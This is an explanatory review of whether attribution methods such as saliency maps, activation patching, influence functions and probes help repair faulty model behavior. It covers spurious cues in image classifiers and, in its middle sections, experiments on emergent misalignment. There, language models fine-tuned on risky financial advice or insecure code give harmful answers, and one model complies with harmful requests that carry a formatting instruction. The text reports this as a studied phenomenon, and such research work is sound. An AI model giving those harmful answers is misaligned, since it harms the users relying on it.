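# Does attribution evidence lead to successful fixes of model behavior?

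## What attribution evidence is and what counts as a fix

In machine learning, attribution means estimating how much a part of the input, the model or the training data contributed to the model's output. Researchers developed attribution methods mainly to explain neural networks, which nobody can understand just by reading their weights. Using these methods to repair a model is more demanding. Someone finds that a model is biased, states something false or behaves badly, uses an attribution method to find what is responsible, and changes it. Whether the change works is a separate question from whether the attribution contributed to its success.

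Many image classifiers are trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One class is "carton", and many of its training pictures have a watermark across the middle, a line of Chinese characters naming a carton factory or a contact person. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022) drew saliency maps (attributions over the pixels of a picture) for ResNet-50, a standard classifier, and the maps highlighted the characters. The watermark is a spurious cue, because it predicts the label in the training data but isn't part of what makes an object a carton. No carton picture in the validation set has the watermark, and the model gets only 48% of those pictures right, against 76% over all classes. When Li and colleagues added a similar watermark to every validation picture, overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while accuracy on cartons rose by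 40 points.

Once the developer knows what is wrong, they still have to decide what to change. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) describe several options in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Deleting the watermarked pictures and retraining is simple, but it loses whatever else the model learned from those pictures and requires a full training run. The developer can instead paste the watermark onto pictures of every class and train further, so that the watermark no longer helps the model predict the class. They can also leave the weights unchanged, find the direction in the model's internal activity that encodes the watermark, and hold every picture at the same fixed value along that direction. This assumes that the direction encodes nothing else useful. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) tried a cruder method in *Mark My Words*. They ranked the units in a trained network's last layer before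 the output by how well each one distinguished watermarked pictures from clean ones, then trained a new classifier on that layer without the highest-ranked units. Leaving out 0.5% of the units significantly reduced the reliance on watermarks, and leaving out up to 10% did not significantly reduce accuracy.

The saliency map is compatible with every one of these repairs.

### Three kinds of attribution

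Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that methods for attributing a model's behavior to its inputs, components or training data are largely the same. All three kinds use the same few techniques: changing something and observing the output, taking a gradient, or fitting a simple linear model to approximate the full model.

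Input attribution scores each pixel or word of one input. It suggests changing what the model can learn from similar inputs, by masking the cue, varying it in training or penalizing reliance on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), heatmaps of a fish classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on web pictures and their captions, showed that part of its high accuracy came from a logo in the lower left corner. Each heatmap concerns only one output, but the same fault may affect many others. Bykov and colleagues checked 20 ImageNet models and found that Chinese watermarks also affected classes such as "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were susceptible.

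Component attribution scores the parts inside the model. A part can be a single neuron, an attention head (a unit that carries information from one position in a text to another), a whole layer, or a circuit made of several of these. Localization is the claim that a behavior depends mainly on a few parts. If that is true, the obvious repair is to remove those parts, edit their weights, or adjust their activity while the model runs.

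Training-data attribution scores each training example by its effect on the model's output. The reference method for measuring this effect is to remove one example, retrain the model and compare the outputs. Doing this for every example in a large dataset takes too much compute, so researchers use approximations such as influence functions. The fix is to delete, relabel or reweight the highest-scoring examples and retrain.

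A developer can use more than one kind of attribution evidence. For example, after the pixel map highlights the characters, a natural next step is to search the training folder for them.

### Ablation, patching and the first-order estimate

The direct way to learn what a component contributes is to change it and run the model again. Ablation sets its value to zero, or to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside a network.

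Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's value with the value it takes on a different input. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three runs. The first stores the model's internal activity as it completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The second uses the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activity at one layer and one word position with the stored Eiffel Tower activity. If the answer shifts toward "Paris", that activity was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. Everything the prompts share, such as the language and the fact that they concern a location, stays constant.

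The direction of patching matters a lot for repair. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patching clean activity into a corrupted run, which tests whether a part is sufficient to restore a behavior, from patching corrupted activity into a clean run, which tests whether the part is necessary for it. If either of two heads can do a job alone, restoring either one brings the behavior back, but breaking only one changes nothing. Real models contain backup heads that behave somewhat like this. In one study they cite, backup heads compensated for about 70% of what the ablated part had contributed. Someone who wants to remove a behavior can therefore find a part that is sufficient for it, delete that part, and still be left with most of the behavior.

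Patching is also expensive, because every component needs its own run. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron values to test for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from Google DeepMind. The usual shortcut is a first-order estimate:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (\text{baseline value} - \text{actual value}) \times \text{gradient}$$

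The gradient is the rate at which the output score changes as the component's value changes, taken at the actual value. The baseline is the replacement value, which can be zero, an average, or the value from another prompt. If a component has many numbers, the product is summed over all of them. Two forward runs and one backward run give the estimate for every component on a pair of prompts. The same formula works for pixels, often with a black image as the baseline, though many authors reverse the sign.

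The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the actual value to the baseline. Often it doesn't. Let $a$ be the activity of a unit that detects the watermark, and let the carton score be

$$M(a) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a)$$

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The score equals $a$ until $a$ reaches 1, and from there it stays at 1. (The function comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*; the watermark unit is only an illustration.)

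| Actual value | Baseline | Gradient at actual value | Estimated effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | +2 | +1 |

With a faint watermark ($a = 0.8$), the estimate is exact. With a strong one ($a = 2$), the score has saturated, so a small change to the unit has no effect and the estimate is zero, even though ablating the unit reduces the carton score to zero. A developer who trusted the estimate would leave the unit that causes the problem unchanged. If the unit instead starts at 0 and is patched to 2, the estimate is twice the true effect.

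One remedy is to average the gradient at many points between the baseline and the actual value, as Sundararajan and colleagues do in integrated gradients. Between 0 and 2, the gradient is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the other half. The average is 0.5, and (0 − 2) × 0.5 gives −1, which matches the measured effect. The method takes some 20 to 300 calls to the model for one input. DeepLIFT, the method of *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), handles flat regions in a related way, by using the difference from a reference value instead of the gradient alone.

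These errors can be large in real language models. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared first-order estimates with patched effects for the connections between components and found a fairly weak correlation (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the patched effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Across fourteen pairs of model and task, it ranged from about 7% to 69%. In GPT-2, on a task where the model must work out which of two people receives something, one attention head ranked 7th by patching and 27th by the estimate.

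Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to the network downstream of the component, and they correct for it with a second-order term, $\frac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} H \delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in the component's value and $H$ is the curvature of the output score. This usually helps, and it moved the misplaced head up to 12th. But for Pythia-410M, the changes were so large that a single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%. The error fell, to 18%, only when they split the change into several steps. (In the toy example, a single correction would do nothing, because the curvature at 2 is zero.) *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) still calls the adequacy of the first-order approximation an open problem.

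The estimate is still a decent screen. On that GPT-2 task, it recovered 95% of the 20 heads that patching identified. Kramár and colleagues recommend using it to rank components and then patching the top candidates. This removes components with inflated scores, but it doesn't catch the saturated unit with a score of zero, which is never among the top candidates. They therefore also patch random groups of the remaining components to check how much the screen could have missed.

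### Reading features and changing behavior

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward targets for attribution. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to reconstruct a model's internal activity from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the activity and, ideally, to a concept a person can name. Attribution can then score features instead of neurons.

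A simpler method is to train a probe, a classifier (often a logistic regression) that uses the model's internal activity to tell examples with some property from examples without it. High accuracy shows that the information is present where the activity was collected, but not that the model uses it.

Steering adds or subtracts a direction while the model runs. The direction may come from an SAE feature, a probe, or the difference between the model's average activity on two sets of examples. *SwordBench* (2026) tests steering on a problem similar to the carton problem, in which pictures carry the name of a wrong class as a watermark. The watermark significantly lowers the accuracy of CLIP and a similar model, SigLIP.

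Ordinary training needs no attribution. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce example answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same question, one marked better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, with both probabilities measured against those of the model before training. Either method can serve as a baseline, meaning a fix that uses no knowledge of the model's internals, or as an attribution-guided fix if researchers use attribution to choose the training examples or the weights to train.

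### Three claims that are easy to run together

The statement "We found the part responsible, we changed it, and the behavior went away" contains three claims: that the attribution is faithful to the model, meaning that the part it picked out drives the behavior; that the fix works; and that the fix worked because of the attribution.

The last claim is the hardest to establish. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) make it part of their definition, crediting an action to interpretability only if people would not have taken it without the insight. They also ask separately whether an explanation is faithful, whether the part it names is specific to the behavior, and whether the result beats prompting or fine-tuning.

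Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, show that the three claims do not always hold together. They worked with Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and used probes to pick the 16 heads that best separated true answers from false ones. Steering at those heads made the model more truthful, far more than steering at 16 random heads did. That result alone would seem to support all three claims. They then replaced the simple steering vectors with the best edits they could find at the same places, using a training method closely related to DPO. Edits at the probed heads did about as well as training with no restriction on the heads, but edits at random heads often did too. Of 24 single heads drawn at random, 5 were as effective alone, and none of the 5 had high probe accuracy.

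The fix worked, but its success was not evidence that truthfulness is located in the probed heads. Choosing heads by probe still made a large difference when the repair was limited to simple steering vectors. Wang and Veitch suspect that this is partly because the vectors come from the same activity as the probes, so a head with a poor probe also gets a noisy vector. This result covers one model and one behavior, but it suggests that how much an attribution helps can depend on the repair method used after it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues more generally that a successful edit to a model's weights does not by itself show that the location was necessary or that it was the best place to edit.

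Attribution can help people find a problem, and it can help them choose what to change to fix it. In the carton example, the map may have helped by revealing the watermark. Once a person knows about the watermark, they can paste it onto other training pictures without further attribution. In Bykov and colleagues' repair, the ranking of units was also used to choose which ones to leave out. That ranking could be tested against a control that leaves out the same share of units at random.

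Put against such comparisons, an attribution-guided fix can come out in four ways:

- Attribution led to a better fix. The result beats both the cheap baselines and the same change at random targets, without more damage elsewhere.
- Attribution matched a cheaper method. The fix works, but a prompt, plain fine-tuning or a language model that reads through the training data does as well for less effort.
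- Attribution added nothing over a random target. The kind of change did the work, and the choice of where to make it did not matter.
- Attribution misled. It sent the developer to the wrong target, so that the fix failed or did harm, or a better target went untried, as with the saturated unit.

The categories can overlap. Wang and Veitch's optimized edits matched unrestricted training, but they also matched edits to random heads, so the result can't be credited to the probes. A more common problem is that nobody ran the comparison. Orgad and colleagues complain that many interpretability papers lack rigorous comparisons with alternative approaches. Without those comparisons, a fix may work well, but the value of the attribution behind it is unknown.

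## How to test whether attribution deserves the credit

The missing comparisons are easiest to run if the developer plans them before computing any attribution scores. A developer who has already seen the results may be tempted to pick the measure, prompts or baseline that makes the favored fix look good.

### What to compare

The plan starts with a way to measure the bad behavior, and small choices in how to measure it can change the result a lot. Many recent experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Usually a second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment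 Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the researchers who discovered the effect measured a rate of 20% on eight questions they had selected and 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the rate also depends on the judge and the thresholds. A model that has merely become less capable can also look misaligned.

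The final measurement should use different prompts from the attribution. Otherwise the fix may work only on the prompts used to find it. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples that affect whether a model declines unanswerable questions. They computed their attribution scores from 300 such questions, none of which appeared in the training data or the evaluation.

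The developer should then compare the fix with several baselines. The simplest is the unchanged model. If the fix involves retraining, the developer should also retrain on the unmodified data, because retraining alone can shift the behavior. Luo and colleagues also kept the training examples in the same order in every run.

The random-target control shows whether the choice of target mattered. Luo and colleagues draw several random sets of the same size as the attributed set. They call the difference in effect between the attributed set and the random ones the selection advantage. A stricter control draws the random targets from the same category as the attributed ones. Ai2, the institute behind the Olmo language models, describes an experiment in which researchers made Olmo 3 unlearn the literary documents that most influenced its social reasoning. The model's score on a social reasoning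 test fell further than when it unlearned random literary documents, so the category alone can't explain the drop.

The plan also needs a simple baseline, such as a prompt or plain fine-tuning. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that even BM25, a standard keyword search formula, outperforms gradient-based attribution on some benchmarks, though it does worse on others.

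An experimenter who planted the cause of a behavior can also run an oracle repair, which removes exactly that cause. If the oracle repair fails, that kind of repair probably could not have worked, so a failed attribution-guided fix is weak evidence about the quality of the attribution. If the oracle repair succeeds, its margin over a random repair shows roughly how much a perfect attribution could have helped.

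Side effects need the same controls as the main result. In a second experiment, Luo and colleagues tried to make a model safer by rewriting the answers in some training examples as refusals. When they chose the examples by influence, the model's safety score on one set of harmful requests rose from 0.792 to 0.880, but its score on XSTest, which checks that a model doesn't refuse harmless requests, fell from 0.516 to 0.252. Rewriting random examples left both scores almost unchanged (0.795 and 0.504), so choosing the examples by influence increased the damage as well as the benefit. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) recommends deciding in advance how much loss elsewhere is acceptable.

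They also want the total cost to include discovery, the work of finding out what to change, and they would give the baselines the same budget. Including discovery can change a comparison considerably. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), scoring a training set with a probe costs about $30, against $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language-model judge. But the $30 doesn't include building the probe. For that, the researchers generated 8,000 prompts and sampled 100 answers to each, with and without an added formatting instruction, from two versions of the model. That makes 3.2 million answers to generate and score. A judge that needs only a description of what to look for has no comparable cost.

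### A test with a planted cause

In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee ran a small experiment that met most of these conditions. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which are known to cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 benign conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset. Fine-tuning on the mixture made a model misaligned, while fine-tuning on the benign conversations alone did not. For each method, they scored all 12,000 documents, removed the 6,000 with the highest scores, retrained, and measured misalignment on eight questions with 100 answers each.

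The methods work quite differently. EK-FAC is a way of computing influence functions for large models. The influence of a training example $z$ on a measured behavior $f$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

where $L(z)$ is the model's loss on that example, both gradients are with respect to the weights, and $H$ is the curvature of the training loss. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight in training would increase $f$. Computing $H^{-1}$ exactly is not feasible for a large model, and EK-FAC approximates it.

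The activation method compares the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. It averages the change over prompts that bring out the behavior, then scores each document by how closely the direction of its own change matches that average. Rosser and Lee trained the probe on synthetic answers that show the behavior strongly or not at all. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, scores each document from −5 to 5 using only its text and a rubric describing the behavior.

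| Documents removed by | Finance removed | Benign removed | Misaligned answers | Drop from no removal (points) | Drop beyond random (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 0 | 18.72% | – | – |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% | 4.78 | 0 |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% | 6.57 | 1.79 |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% | 12.58 | 7.80 |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% | 16.07 | 11.29 |
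| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% | 18.72 | 13.94 |
| Oracle (true source labels) | 6,000 | 0 | 0.00% | 18.72 | 13.94 |

Without the random control, EK-FAC would look like a moderate success, since misalignment fell by about a third. But removing any 6,000 documents also removes about half of the bad ones, and that alone accounts for most of the fall:

$$\underbrace{18.72 - 12.15}_{6.57} = \underbrace{(18.72 - 13.94)}_{4.78\ \text{from random removal}} + \underbrace{(13.94 - 12.15)}_{1.79\ \text{from the choice of documents}}$$

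Removing half the data accounted for 73% of the improvement. Based on the oracle, a perfect choice of data to remove could have beaten random removal by 13.94 points. EK-FAC achieved 13% of that gain and the probe achieved 81%.

### Why reading the text was enough

The judge's task was easy because risky financial advice is easy to recognize and the rubric described the behavior to look for. The two halves of the data also differ in topic. The prompt told the judge to ignore topic and score how the assistant responded, but the test didn't include a search for financial words, which might have separated the halves nearly as well as the judge did.

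EK-FAC estimates the effect of a tiny change in one example's weight. Removing half of the dataset is a much larger change, and Matlin and colleagues caution that an estimate made for reweighting doesn't carry over to removal. This can't be the whole explanation, because EK-FAC removed more finance documents than the activation method did, yet left about twice as much misalignment. In similar tests with half-bad datasets, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) found in *Concept Influence* that some bad examples cause more misalignment than others, so the activation method may have removed fewer bad documents but more harmful ones. Or the difference may be noise.

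In Rosser and Lee's wider experiments, the judge cost more than EK-FAC, although retraining cost more than any of the scoring methods.

A judge that reads the training examples doesn't always beat attribution. Goodfire studied a fault that nobody had planted. After preference training, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. Removing the 30,000 training pairs that a probe ranked highest, out of 378,000, cut harmful responses by 63%, more than removing the same number chosen by a judge or a gradient-based method. With the smallest removals, the judge and the gradient method did better. The judge scored only how much more toxic the preferred answer was than the rejected one, so a better rubric might have narrowed the gap. Some causes may be hard to see in the text. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces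 a model's confusion about dates largely to unexpected transfer from the model that wrote its training examples. When Rosser and Lee moved on to ordinary fine-tuning data, their judge did no better than random removal on most behaviors.

### What noise would do to the ranking

Each rate in the planted-data test is calculated from about 800 answers. If those answers were independent, the 1.79-point gap between EK-FAC and random removal would have a standard error of about 1.7 points and a 95% interval from roughly −1.5 to 5.1. Even under this generous assumption, the test doesn't show whether EK-FAC beat random removal.

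Treating answers as independent overstates the precision of a result, because answers to the same question tend to be alike. Nadaf therefore treats the question, not the answer, as the unit of evidence. In one of his experiments, 2,100 answers from three training runs gave a misalignment rate of 27.7%, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%, or about ±7 points. Treating the answers as independent would have given about ±2 points. Rosser and Lee used only eight questions, so sampling more answers to each would not have made their results much more precise.

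Retraining on identical data can produce a different model because the starting weights and the order of the data are partly random. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025), Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues therefore argue that attribution should predict how a change to the data shifts the distribution of possible models, not the result of one run. Attribution scores vary too. *f-INE* (2025) shows that the same example can get a high influence score when it comes early in training and a much lower one when it comes late. *LoRIF* (2026) averages over 50 training seeds to measure the effect of removing single examples from GPT-2's training data.

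Rosser and Lee report one rate per condition, with only one random set, so a second run could easily reverse the order of EK-FAC and random removal. The 4.78 points credited to random removal are also uncertain, as are any figures calculated from them. The activation method's 7.8-point lead over random removal is more convincing but not conclusive. The probe and the judge beat random removal by 11 and 14 points, and those leads would probably hold in a second run. However, a difference of 2.65 points on eight questions is weak evidence that the judge is better than the probe.

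The size of the effect can also depend on the model. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on a similar half-and-half mixture of risky financial advice and UltraChat and measured 18% misalignment (±8 points). Gemma-2-9B showed almost none with the same kind of mixture. A useful repetition would therefore include more questions, several seeds, several random sets and at least one other model.

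### Five questions about the evidence

Suppose the judge's advantage holds up. The test would then show that removing the documents it chose fixes the model, but not why. Matlin and colleagues separate five questions about training data, each of which needs its own evidence:

1. Which data contributed? Attribution scores can address this, for a stated behavior and a stated change to the data. They don't show that the same data will matter in a later training decision.
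2. What might explain the contribution? A researcher can read the high-scoring documents, look for patterns and compare rival explanations. A pattern that makes sense to a person may still not be what the model learned from.
3. Does the relationship predict unseen outcomes? This requires checking predictions against evidence that played no part in making them. Predicting attribution scores well is not the same as predicting what happens when the data change.
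4. Does changing the data help? This requires a comparison that isolates the change and measures its effects on the target and elsewhere. Success doesn't show that the reason for making the change was right, or that the change will work in another setting.
5. How does the data shape the model's computation? The answer is a separately tested account connecting the data to the model's internals and its behavior. Such an account doesn't identify the best data to use next.

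A developer doesn't have to answer these questions in order. Someone who only needs a working fix can answer the fourth and leave the fifth unanswered.

The planted-data test partly answers the fourth question, since it measured misalignment but not side effects. It doesn't answer the second. Every document with bad advice was also about finance, while the benign half was general conversation. Removing the finance documents therefore removes both the bad advice and the finance topic, and either could have caused the misalignment, though bad advice is the more obvious explanation. The oracle has the same problem. A better control is to train on the same questions with good answers. Domingues and colleagues did this in a separate experiment for twelve of the thirteen harmful datasets they studied and found almost no emergent misalignment in the control models, which is much stronger evidence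 that the answers are responsible.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair that seemed to come from safe advice but depended largely on the length of the answers. The researchers made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe answers to the same questions. Misalignment fell sharply within 40 examples, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again.

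## Finding a classifier's fault with saliency maps

Rosser and Lee knew what had made their model misaligned because they had introduced the cause themselves. Someone with a real image or text classifier usually doesn't know the cause of a fault, and may not be able to tell from the classifier's accuracy that it has one. Developers typically split one dataset into training, validation and test sets. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, all three sets then often contain the same spurious cues, so a model that relies on those cues scores well on each.

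A saliency map could expose such a cue before deployment. Tests since 2018 suggest that maps help confirm that a model relies on a visible cue the developer already suspects. They are much less useful for finding a cue that nobody suspects, or one spread over the whole picture. Most exceptions come from comparing many maps at once.

### From one map to many

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as it passes them back through the network. Grad-CAM takes the gradient at the last convolutional layer, so it gives a coarser map of regions. A text classifier represents each word as a list of numbers, and adding up the scores of those numbers gives one score per word.

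Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score itself among the pixels. It starts at the output and works back one layer at a time:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of neuron $j$, and $z_{ij}$ is what neuron $i$ in the layer below contributed to neuron $j$. If a neuron has relevance 0.9 and two neurons below contributed 2 and 1 to it, their shares of that relevance are 0.6 and 0.3. Each step preserves the total, so the pixel scores add up to the class score.

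Nobody can study thousands of maps closely, so *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts maps into groups. SpRAy computes an LRP map for every picture of interest, shrinks the maps to a common size, and applies spectral clustering, which links similar maps and finds groups with strong links inside and weak links between them. The clustering also produces a list of eigenvalues, where a large jump between neighboring values indicates well-separated groups. A person then inspects a few groups instead of every map. If all the maps in one group highlight the same corner, those pictures probably share a cue there.

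### A source tag and a pandemic

Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 pictures in 20 classes. One was a neural network and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both had excellent test accuracy on classes such as "horse". For horse pictures, the neural network's saliency maps highlighted the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector model's highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag there, which nobody had noticed.

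The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which greatly lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score and left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

SpRAy also found the tag, in two of its four groups of horse maps (one for upright pictures and one for wide ones). It then found a fault in the neural network that people had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes. The network needed square inputs, so the software padded the edges of each picture, and for aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding as a cue, and changing the padding method strongly affected the output. Finding this fault required comparing many maps.

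Other checks might have exposed both faults. Horse pictures from another source would probably have lowered the Fisher vector model's accuracy, but without showing why. Comparing accuracy on tagged and untagged horses would have shown why, but only someone who had noticed the tags could have made that comparison. Running the neural network with a different kind of padding takes little effort and needs no map, but someone has to think of trying it.

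In the second well-known case, the test on outside data came before the saliency maps. Early in the pandemic, several groups published neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built a model the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images from publications and websites and 112,120 negative images from one American hospital. The model did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. A model trained on the Spanish images also did poorly on the first dataset, even though its positive and negative images came from the same region.

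The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted image edges, the diaphragm, arrows and the markers that show the left or right side of the body. To test the markers, DeGrave and colleagues swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's log odds more than the marker did, and none lowered the positive image's log odds as much.

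So the maps suggested causes that held up when tested, but they did not reveal that the model was faulty. There was also a simpler way to find possible causes. DeGrave and colleagues averaged all the images in each collection, and the averages differed visibly in their side markers and borders. Anyone who read how the earlier groups had assembled their data could also have expected trouble.

Testing a model on images from a new hospital can also miss a shortcut, because accuracy doesn't fall if the shortcut works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that neural networks can still recognize a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. A COVID-19 model could use either as a shortcut and still pass the test. A saliency map may not do much to expose these shortcuts either, since such cues can affect large parts of the image and a highlighted chest looks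 medically reasonable.

*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports a similar mixture in a later model. The saliency maps consistently highlighted clinically relevant regions, but the more detailed maps also highlighted tubes, monitor wiring and annotations. Such highlights are grounds for suspecting a fault, but confirming it requires editing the image and measuring how the model's output changes.

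### Maps that hardly depend on the model

Some saliency maps look almost the same whether or not the model has learned anything. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps after each step. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, however much of the network was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several layers were randomized, although the signs of the scores soon bore no relation to the original ones.

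"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested networks trained on shuffled labels, which force a network to memorize its training pictures. Guided backpropagation maps of these networks still highlighted plausible parts of the image. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures strikingly similar to some of the maps.

Later work narrowed this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tested several methods that leave the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, and found that all of their maps change when the model's weights are randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the test depends on the pictures. When each picture contained several objects and only one determined the label, even guided backpropagation passed.

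A saliency map that responds to the weights can still indicate a fault that the classifier doesn't have. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same pictures. In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each had it, so the watermark didn't help predict the label. The third had no watermarks. They measured performance as the chance, in percent, that a network scores a random dog picture above a random cat picture. The network trained on uneven watermarks reached 92 on pictures with the same uneven watermarks, but 79 on pictures with balanced ones. The network trained on balanced watermarks reached 89 on both.

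The performance test therefore exposed the shortcut easily, but the maps did not. Five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study, highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of network. The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods gave that area, while whether the watermark had predicted the class in training explained at most 3%.

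This weakens the horse maps as evidence, but the cutting and pasting also supports the horse diagnosis. Clark and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, so signed maps might do better. In the 2018 experiment, the signs were the part of the integrated gradients maps that changed most. Still, a false alarm can lead a developer to make a useless repair, such as training a model to ignore an area that it already ignores.

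### When the user doesn't know the cue

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted several faults to test which ones saliency maps could expose. In one experiment, every bird in the training data appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned the backgrounds so well that it classified backgrounds with no animal in them with 97% accuracy, and its saliency maps gave the backgrounds a lot of weight. Most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 for similarity to an ideal map of the background, where 1 means identical, but two scored below 0.1.

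Mislabeled training pictures were harder to spot. After the researchers flipped 10% of the labels, a mislabeled picture's map looked much like the map from a model trained with the correct label (similarity 0.73 to 0.99). Presumably both models relied on the same animal in the picture, so the map doesn't show that the label was wrong.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. Participants saw each model's predictions and maps, then rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend it. They gave models trained on wrong labels median ratings of 1 or 2, mainly because the predictions were wrong. The model that relied on backgrounds got medians of 2 or 3. Most participants noticed that its maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended it.

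In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues distinguished known cues from unknown ones. In X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they tied one class to a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on a cue if adding it made the model assign more than 85% of pictures from other classes to that class. They counted a model as normal if the figure was below 10% for every cue.

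The table shows how closely the maps of tagged pictures matched an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Task | Map | Model that relies on the tag | Normal model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Bone age | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Bone age | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 |
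| Knee | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dog breed | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breed | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dog breed | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In the last column, the normal models' maps highlight the tag nearly as much as the maps of models that rely on it, so the maps are worse detectors than the other columns suggest. For dog breeds, the gradient map matches the tag better in the model that doesn't rely on it. For the blurred background, no map was reliable even when the researchers knew what to look for.

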